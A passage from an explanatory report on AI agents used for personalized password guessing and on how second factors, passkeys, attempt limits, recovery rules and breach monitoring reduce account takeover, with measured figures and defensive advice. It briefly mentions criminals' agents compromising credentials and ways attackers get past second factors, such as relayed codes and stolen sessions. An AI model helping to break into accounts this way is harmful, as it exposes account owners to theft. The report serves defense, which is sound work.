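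The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that personalized guessing is rare. Suppose agents had broken into 1,000 accounts this way, and each break-in had a one in 10,000 chance that someone would recognize the method and publish the case. The chance of no published cases would still be about 90%. Advertisements on criminal forums suggest that demand is low. Google Threat Intelligence Group's list of the main abilities that sellers of AI tools advertised in 2025 included phishing, malware and research but not password guessing. However, attackers who build their own guessers have no reason to advertise them.

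Most of the public evidence also comes from companies that sell security products and gain customers when people are worried. Their findings can still be true, and some of the most useful are not alarming: Dragos reported that the guesses failed, Amazon that the attacker it described gave up on well-defended targets, and Cequence that a supposed AI agent was an ordinary bot. Broad statements deserve more caution. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be true, but "some capacity" covers everything from a scammer using a chatbot to fix the spelling in an email to an operator whose agents break into 27 companies.

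## Which defenses reduce the risk, and by how much?

Requiring a second login factor has the largest measured effect. In Microsoft's data from 2022, it stopped about 99% of attackers who already had the correct password. In Google's data from 2018, codes sent by text message stopped only 76% of attempts by attackers who had singled out their victims. The advantage an agent gains from guessing passwords better depends heavily on which of these groups it resembles.

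The other defenses act at different points in an attack, and each leaves something open.

| Defense | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt limits | Long lists of guesses | The first few guesses on each account |
| Risk-based login checks | Logins that look unusual | Attackers who look like the owner |
| MFA | Use of a correct password on its own | Codes the owner passes on, stolen sessions, account recovery |
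| Passkeys | Guessing, reuse and fake login pages | Fallback passwords, stolen sessions, account recovery |
| Unique random passwords | Guesses from personal facts or old passwords | Phishing and theft from the user's device |
| Breach monitoring | Known leaked passwords | Unknown leaks, and warnings that people ignore |

### Attempt limits and login checks

A limit on wrong passwords stops attackers who need many guesses. If a service cuts its limit from 100 attempts to ten, the share of successful attacks it prevents is

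$$1 - \frac{S(10)}{S(100)}$$

Lowering the limit on guesses would have prevented only about 9% of successes in the laboratory tests with old passwords. The same cut would have prevented 45% at Cornell, where screening had already blocked nearly all exact copies of leaked passwords. A low limit is therefore much more useful at a service that also blocks leaked passwords.

Limits on failed logins per account do little against someone who tries one leaked password on each of thousands of accounts, which is how most of the large attacks recorded at universities worked. A very low limit would also let anyone lock Mira out of her account by entering wrong passwords on purpose. NIST chose its maximum of 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the need for owners to recover locked accounts. The limit also applies to login codes, where an attacker with 100 tries has about a one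 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

Risk-based login checks look at signals such as the location, device and network behind a login. If something seems unusual, the service asks for more proof, even from someone with the right password. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) found that Google's checks blocked over 99.99% of automated hijacking attempts and 92% of attacks that began with phishing.

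Both figures probably overstate the protection against a careful agent. The data on automated attempts include only those that Google's software recognized as bots, so they omit any bot that passed for a person. The challenges in the phishing data all followed a login from a country new to the account, and an attacker who appeared to be nearby might have faced fewer. A telecom company mistook a genuine agent for an ordinary desktop browser, which suggests that current agents can look less like bots than the software of 2018 did.

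### Second factors, by type

Doerfler and colleagues also compared the challenges, using more than 350,000 hijacking attempts from early 2018. About 300,000 came from bots and 51,000 from phishers. Another 453 came from attackers targeting 214 particular people. The researchers counted an attempt as stopped if the attacker failed the challenge, skipped it or gave up.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
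|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

The figures for targeted attackers are the least precise. The 95% margin of error is 6 percentage points for text messages, 9 for prompts, and at least 20 for the questions about a phone number or email address. Prompts still did significantly better than text messages. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt can show the owner where the login is coming from, and a texted code does not.

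In the bottom three rows, the attacker needs only information, so an agent's research could help directly. Bots named the right backup email address 27% of the time, probably because leaks contained it. Agents found phone numbers for most professors, which would rarely help an attacker guess a password but could let them answer a weak login challenge.

Bots never got past a texted code or a login prompt, but Doerfler and colleagues warn that bots sometimes only check whether a password works, so the figures may underestimate what automation could do. An agent that only submits passwords is like one of these bots. If it can also persuade people to approve a login or share a code, the figures for phishers and targeted attackers are a better guide, and the agent could target far more people than a human attacker could.

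Attackers can also try more than once. The targeted attackers who succeeded faced between one and nine challenges on an account, and those who failed faced up to 12 before giving up. The 76% is a rate per challenge, so the share of accounts protected was probably lower. If each of three text-message challenges independently had a 76% chance of stopping an attacker, the attacker would get through at least one 56% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an owner who ignores the first suspicious message will probably ignore the next, but the single-attempt figure still overstates the protection.

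Microsoft's figures are higher. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts that companies and other organizations provide to their staff and customers. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had compromised overall. They put the share at 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, so the reduction in risk was

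$$1 - \frac{0.0079\%}{1.0071\%} = 99.22\%$$

Some of the 99.22% reduction may be due to other defenses, because MFA was not randomly assigned to these accounts. An organization that requires MFA may also train its staff better or block suspicious logins more often.

A second test in the same study is more relevant to password guessing because the attackers already had the correct password. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, 7,861 had MFA and were definitely attacked with the right password. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks, so attackers got into about 113 accounts. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases, and authenticator apps, which generate a code or let the owner approve the login, failed in just under 1%.

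Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, based on how often each method failed. Text messages worked 98.3% of the time and the app 99.0%. Someone with no second factor therefore gains much more by turning on text messages than by later switching to an app, at least against the attackers in this data.

The Google and Microsoft results are compatible because they cover different kinds of attack. The attackers in Microsoft's study had leaked passwords, and most were probably working through long lists, while the smallest group of attackers in Google's study had chosen individual targets and had time to spend on them. If the scale view is right, agents will reduce the effort that targeted attacks take, so Google's less reassuring figures for those attacks may become more relevant. Both studies predate today's agents, and neither shows how well the same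 second factors would work in 2026.

In a more recent study, *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2025) examined the published policies of 135 colleges in the United States and Canada, with data updated to May 2025. Of these colleges, 70% required MFA for everyone and another 11% for some people. Among small regional colleges in the US, only 55% required it for at least some people. The researchers chose highly ranked institutions and did not check whether the policies were enforced, so the true rate across higher education is probably lower. The rate at online shops may also differ.

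Attackers can also get around a second factor in several ways. NIST points out that if the owner types a code into a fake site, an impostor can relay it to the real one. Attackers have also sent people repeated approval requests until they accepted one to make the requests stop, so NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask the owner only to compare two codes and approve. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) adds session theft, in which the attacker steals the data that keeps a browser logged in and so does not have to log in.

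Software flaws can also let attackers bypass the second factor. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that criminals had used AI to develop such a bypass for a popular administration tool. They still needed valid login details, and Google may have stopped them before they used it.

### What better guessing is worth behind a second factor

Take 1,000 accounts and suppose that better guessing raises the number of correct passwords from 200 to 250. If a correct password is enough to log in, the attacker gains 50 accounts. If every account has a second factor that stops 99% of correct passwords, the number of compromised accounts rises from 2 to 2.5. In general,

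$$\text{compromised accounts} = N \times S \times b$$

where *N* is the number of accounts, *S* is the share of passwords guessed, and *b* is the share of correct passwords that get past the second factor. Better guessing increases compromises by 25% in both cases, but the absolute gain falls from 50 accounts to half of one.

At $200 per account, the improvement is worth $10,000 without the second factor and $100 with it. If an agent's research costs $2 per person, the attacker spends $2,000 and loses money on the protected accounts. At three cents per person, the research costs $30 and the attacker would still profit. So a second factor does not necessarily make personalized guessing unprofitable when research is that cheap, though it leaves very little to gain.

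All this assumes that the 99% figure stays the same when attackers target the second factor as well as the password. The table uses the measured rates instead.

| Second factor | Correct passwords stopped | Accounts opened, 200 correct | Accounts opened, 250 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 250 |
| Text message, targeted attackers at Google | 76% | 48 | 60 |
| Phone prompt, targeted attackers at Google | 90% | 20 | 25 |
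| Text message, leaked passwords at Microsoft | 98.3% | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Assumed above | 99% | 2 | 2.5 |

If agents got past text-message codes as often as Google's targeted attackers did, they would compromise 60 accounts instead of 2.5. Most of that increase would come from defeating the second factor, and very little from better guessing. An attacker would double the number of compromises by getting past the second factor 2% of the time instead of 1%, even without guessing any better. Doubling it through guessing alone would take 400 correct passwords instead of 200.

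Accounts without a second factor matter even more. Suppose only half of the 1,000 accounts have one, and it blocks 99% of login attempts that use the correct password. Then 101 accounts are breached with the old guesser and about 126 with the new one, and nearly all of them lack a second factor. Against the new guesser, giving everyone a second factor would protect more than 120 of these accounts, while improving the existing ones from 99% to 99.9% would protect about one. The real difference may be larger, because people who have not turned on a second factor may also choose passwords that are easier to guess.

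### Passkeys and account recovery

With a passkey, Mira's device holds a secret key and the shop holds a matching public one. When she logs in, the shop sends a random challenge, her device signs it with the secret key, and the shop checks the signature. She has no password to reuse or base on her birthday, so password guessing has a zero success rate, however many guesses an attacker makes.

A passkey also protects her from fake login pages. Her device chooses the key according to the web address it is connected to, so a site that imitates the shop cannot get a signature that works on the real site. NIST calls a login phishing-resistant only if this kind of protection is built in and does not rely on the user's vigilance. Codes that people type in do not qualify, whether they come from a text message or an app.

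Doerfler and colleagues tested physical security keys, which work on the same principle as passkeys. The keys stopped every attack in the data, including two targeted ones, but with so few cases that the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points. The strongest reason to expect passkeys to work better than codes is therefore their design, which leaves the owner nothing to read out or type into the wrong page.

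Passkeys lose this advantage if the shop still accepts Mira's old password, since an attacker can use that instead. They also do not stop someone from stealing her session after she logs in. Many people copy their passkeys to several devices through an online account, which then needs strong protection too. NIST allows such copying for most purposes but not at its highest security level.

Account recovery is often the weakest part. People lose phones, and Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in an experiment did not have theirs with them when challenged. Services have to let these people back in. If the shop does this by emailing Mira a link, her shop account is only as safe as her email account. If an attacker can open the email accounts of 5% of the shop's 1,000 customers, the attacker can use these links to take over 50 shop accounts, even if every customer uses a passkey.

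Security questions are worse, because an agent may be able to look up the answers. Among the colleges that Apthorpe and colleagues studied, 26% still required them for everyone, against NIST's advice. In Google's data, they stopped 93% of phishing attempts, but that figure overstates how well they work. Phishers who tried to answer were wrong 78% of the time, apparently because the victims had not remembered their own answers. Owners trying to recover an account got only 38% right. A forgotten answer stops a phisher who has to get it from the owner, but may not stop an agent that finds it in a public profile.

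NIST's account recovery rules allow codes that the user saved in advance, codes sent to a registered address or a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which makes it impractical to guess. The service must notify the account owner whenever an account is recovered. This can limit the damage, but the notice may arrive after the attacker is already in. NIST also recommends that people set up at least two ways to log in, so that they don't need account recovery if they lose one.

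### Unique passwords from a password manager

A password manager can generate a different random password for every account and remember them all. If a password has *L* characters drawn at random from a set of *A*, the chance that an attacker finds it within *k* guesses is

$$S(k) = \frac{k}{A^L}$$

Twelve letters and digits, with *A* = 62, give about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> possibilities. Even an offline attacker who made 10<sup>14</sup> guesses would have about a one in 30 million chance of finding the password. Knowing Mira's birthday or her password at the gardening forum would not improve those odds, so neither an agent's research nor a better language model would help.

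The formula applies only to passwords that the password manager generated. Someone who uses a manager to store "tulip77" for ten sites is as exposed as before. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people autofilled their passwords 57% of the time but had not adopted managers for generating new ones. NIST says that managers have been shown to make stronger passwords more likely, particularly when they include a generator, and it requires services to let people use them.

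A unique password also limits the damage from a breach, because it doesn't work on other accounts. It does not stop someone from stealing the password through a fake page or malicious software. A password manager that fills in passwords only at the correct address gives some warning of a fake page, but this doesn't help if the user copies the password over by hand. The manager's own account needs a second factor, since it gives access to every password stored in it.

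### Breach monitoring

A breach-monitoring service may warn people who have not changed their reused passwords by comparing their login details with known leaks. Requiring everyone to send it their real passwords would be dangerous, and early services did not fully solve this problem. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019) showed in simulations that someone who intercepted a request and knew the username could guess the password more easily.

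Newer designs reveal less. Mira's browser hashes her username and sends only the beginning of the hash, which identifies a large group of leaked accounts. It also sends her username and password in a scrambled form that only the browser can unscramble. The service applies its secret key to the scrambled data and returns the result, along with the whole group's entries processed with the same key. The browser removes its own scrambling and looks for a match. The service can see which group Mira belongs to but not her password, and Mira cannot read the other entries.

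Thomas and colleagues tested an early version of a service that warns people when they log in with leaked details, built as a Chrome extension. Over four weeks in 2019, nearly 670,000 people used it for 21 million logins. About 1.5% of the logins involved leaked details, ranging from 0.3% on financial sites to 6.3% on entertainment sites. People changed the password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. In the remaining cases they did neither within the four weeks. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the ones they replaced.

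These people chose to install a security tool, so the general public might respond even less often. If 26% of 1,000 people with a leaked password respond, about 740 remain exposed.

Requiring a password change works much better. *An Empirical Analysis of Enterprise-Wide Mandatory Password Updates* (Mirian, Ho and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,744 university employees who had to choose a new password whether or not the old one had leaked. All but 5.42% did so by the deadline, after repeated emails and then messages that interrupted their logins. The university replaced the remaining passwords with random ones, so no old password still worked. The campaign took about four months and produced 919 requests for help. An employer has more power over its staff than a shop has over its customers, but a shop can also refuse a login until the customer picks a new password.

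A forced password change fails if the new password is a small variation on the old one. Apthorpe and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which researchers could work out 17% of new passwords from the old ones in an online attack. An ordinary breach check would not catch these variations because it detects only exact matches.

In *Might I Get Pwned*, Pal, Islam and colleagues (2021) designed a check that flags passwords similar to leaked ones, as well as exact matches. The service stores likely variants of each leaked password in advance, and the browser can also check some variants of the user's password. In simulations with up to 1,000 guesses per account, this prevented 94% of the credential-tweaking attacks that would have succeeded against exact checks alone. The best attack they considered succeeded against about 16% of accounts protected only by exact checks, so about 1% would remain vulnerable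 with the new check.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, deployed a version of the check. Over one week, it flagged 20% more login attempts than an exact check would have. The attempts included typing mistakes and attacks, so this doesn't mean it protected 20% more people. Checking for variants also makes the service easier to misuse. In one simulation, an attacker who submitted guesses to find out other people's leaked passwords succeeded against 2.8 times as many accounts as with an exact check. Pal and colleagues could generally remove this advantage by excluding from the data the 10,000 most common passwords, which services should forbid anyway.

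The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. Nisenoff and colleagues at the University of Chicago guessed people's reused passwords and compared the dates those passwords were created with the dates the matching leaks became public.

| When the password was in use | Passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Created before the leak became public and still in use when it did | 5,915 |
| Created after the leak became public | 934 |
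| Replaced before the leak became public | 5,398 |

A check when a password is created could have caught at most 934 (14%) of the 6,849 passwords in use after the leak. The other 5,915 looked safe when people chose them, so catching them requires a service to recheck existing passwords whenever a new leak appears. The last group was safe from anyone relying on public leaks, though attackers may have had the data earlier.

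Matching the right people is also difficult. A service that looks only for its customers' exact email addresses will miss those who signed up to other sites with a different address. At Chicago, exact matching would have missed more than half of the vulnerable people.

The current US federal rules, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), address only part of the risk. A service must compare each new or changed password with a list of common, expected or compromised ones. It must force a change if there is evidence of compromise, but it must not require changes on a fixed schedule. The rules set no timetable for rechecking old passwords against new leaks. They also call for comparing whole passwords, so a list that contains "tulip77" does not by itself rule out "tulip78".

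No monitoring service can warn about a leak that only the attacker knows of. A service can partly address this by storing decoy passwords, called honeywords, alongside each real one. Someone who steals the password file cannot easily tell them apart, and trying a decoy sets off an alarm. *Advancing Honeywords* cites industry figures showing that 46% of organizations detected attacks only after attackers had compromised the accounts, and another 27% even later. Honeywords could reveal a password theft sooner, but only if the passwords were stolen from a service that uses them. They would not help Mira's shop notice that someone had stolen her password from the gardening forum.

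### What to do first

For users, the most urgent steps are the ones that protect many accounts at once.

1. Secure the main email account with a passkey or security key if possible, since anyone who controls it can often reset the passwords of other accounts.
2. Use a password manager to replace reused passwords with random ones, starting with accounts that hold money and passwords that have already leaked.
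3. Turn on a second factor for other important accounts. An authenticator app is better than text messages, but text messages are much better than nothing.
4. Check the recovery settings. Remove old phone numbers and email addresses, keep recovery codes offline, and give random answers to any security questions, stored in the password manager.
5. Remove personal details from public profiles last. This does almost nothing to protect a random password, though it may make phishing messages less convincing.

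Services can protect people who never take any of these steps.

1. Offer passkeys and require a second factor on every account that could cause serious harm, including old accounts and older login methods. The accounts without one account for most of the remaining risk.
2. Make recovery as hard to abuse as the normal login. Drop security questions and notify owners of every recovery.
3. Check passwords when people create them and again after each new leak, include close variants, and require a change when there is a match.
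4. Limit attempts on each account and look for suspicious patterns across accounts.
5. Close accounts that nobody uses, because their owners are unlikely to see a warning or change a leaked password.

A small shop that cannot yet require a second factor should start with the third and fourth steps. They protect every customer without requiring any setup from them, and blocking leaked passwords makes a low attempt limit much more effective.
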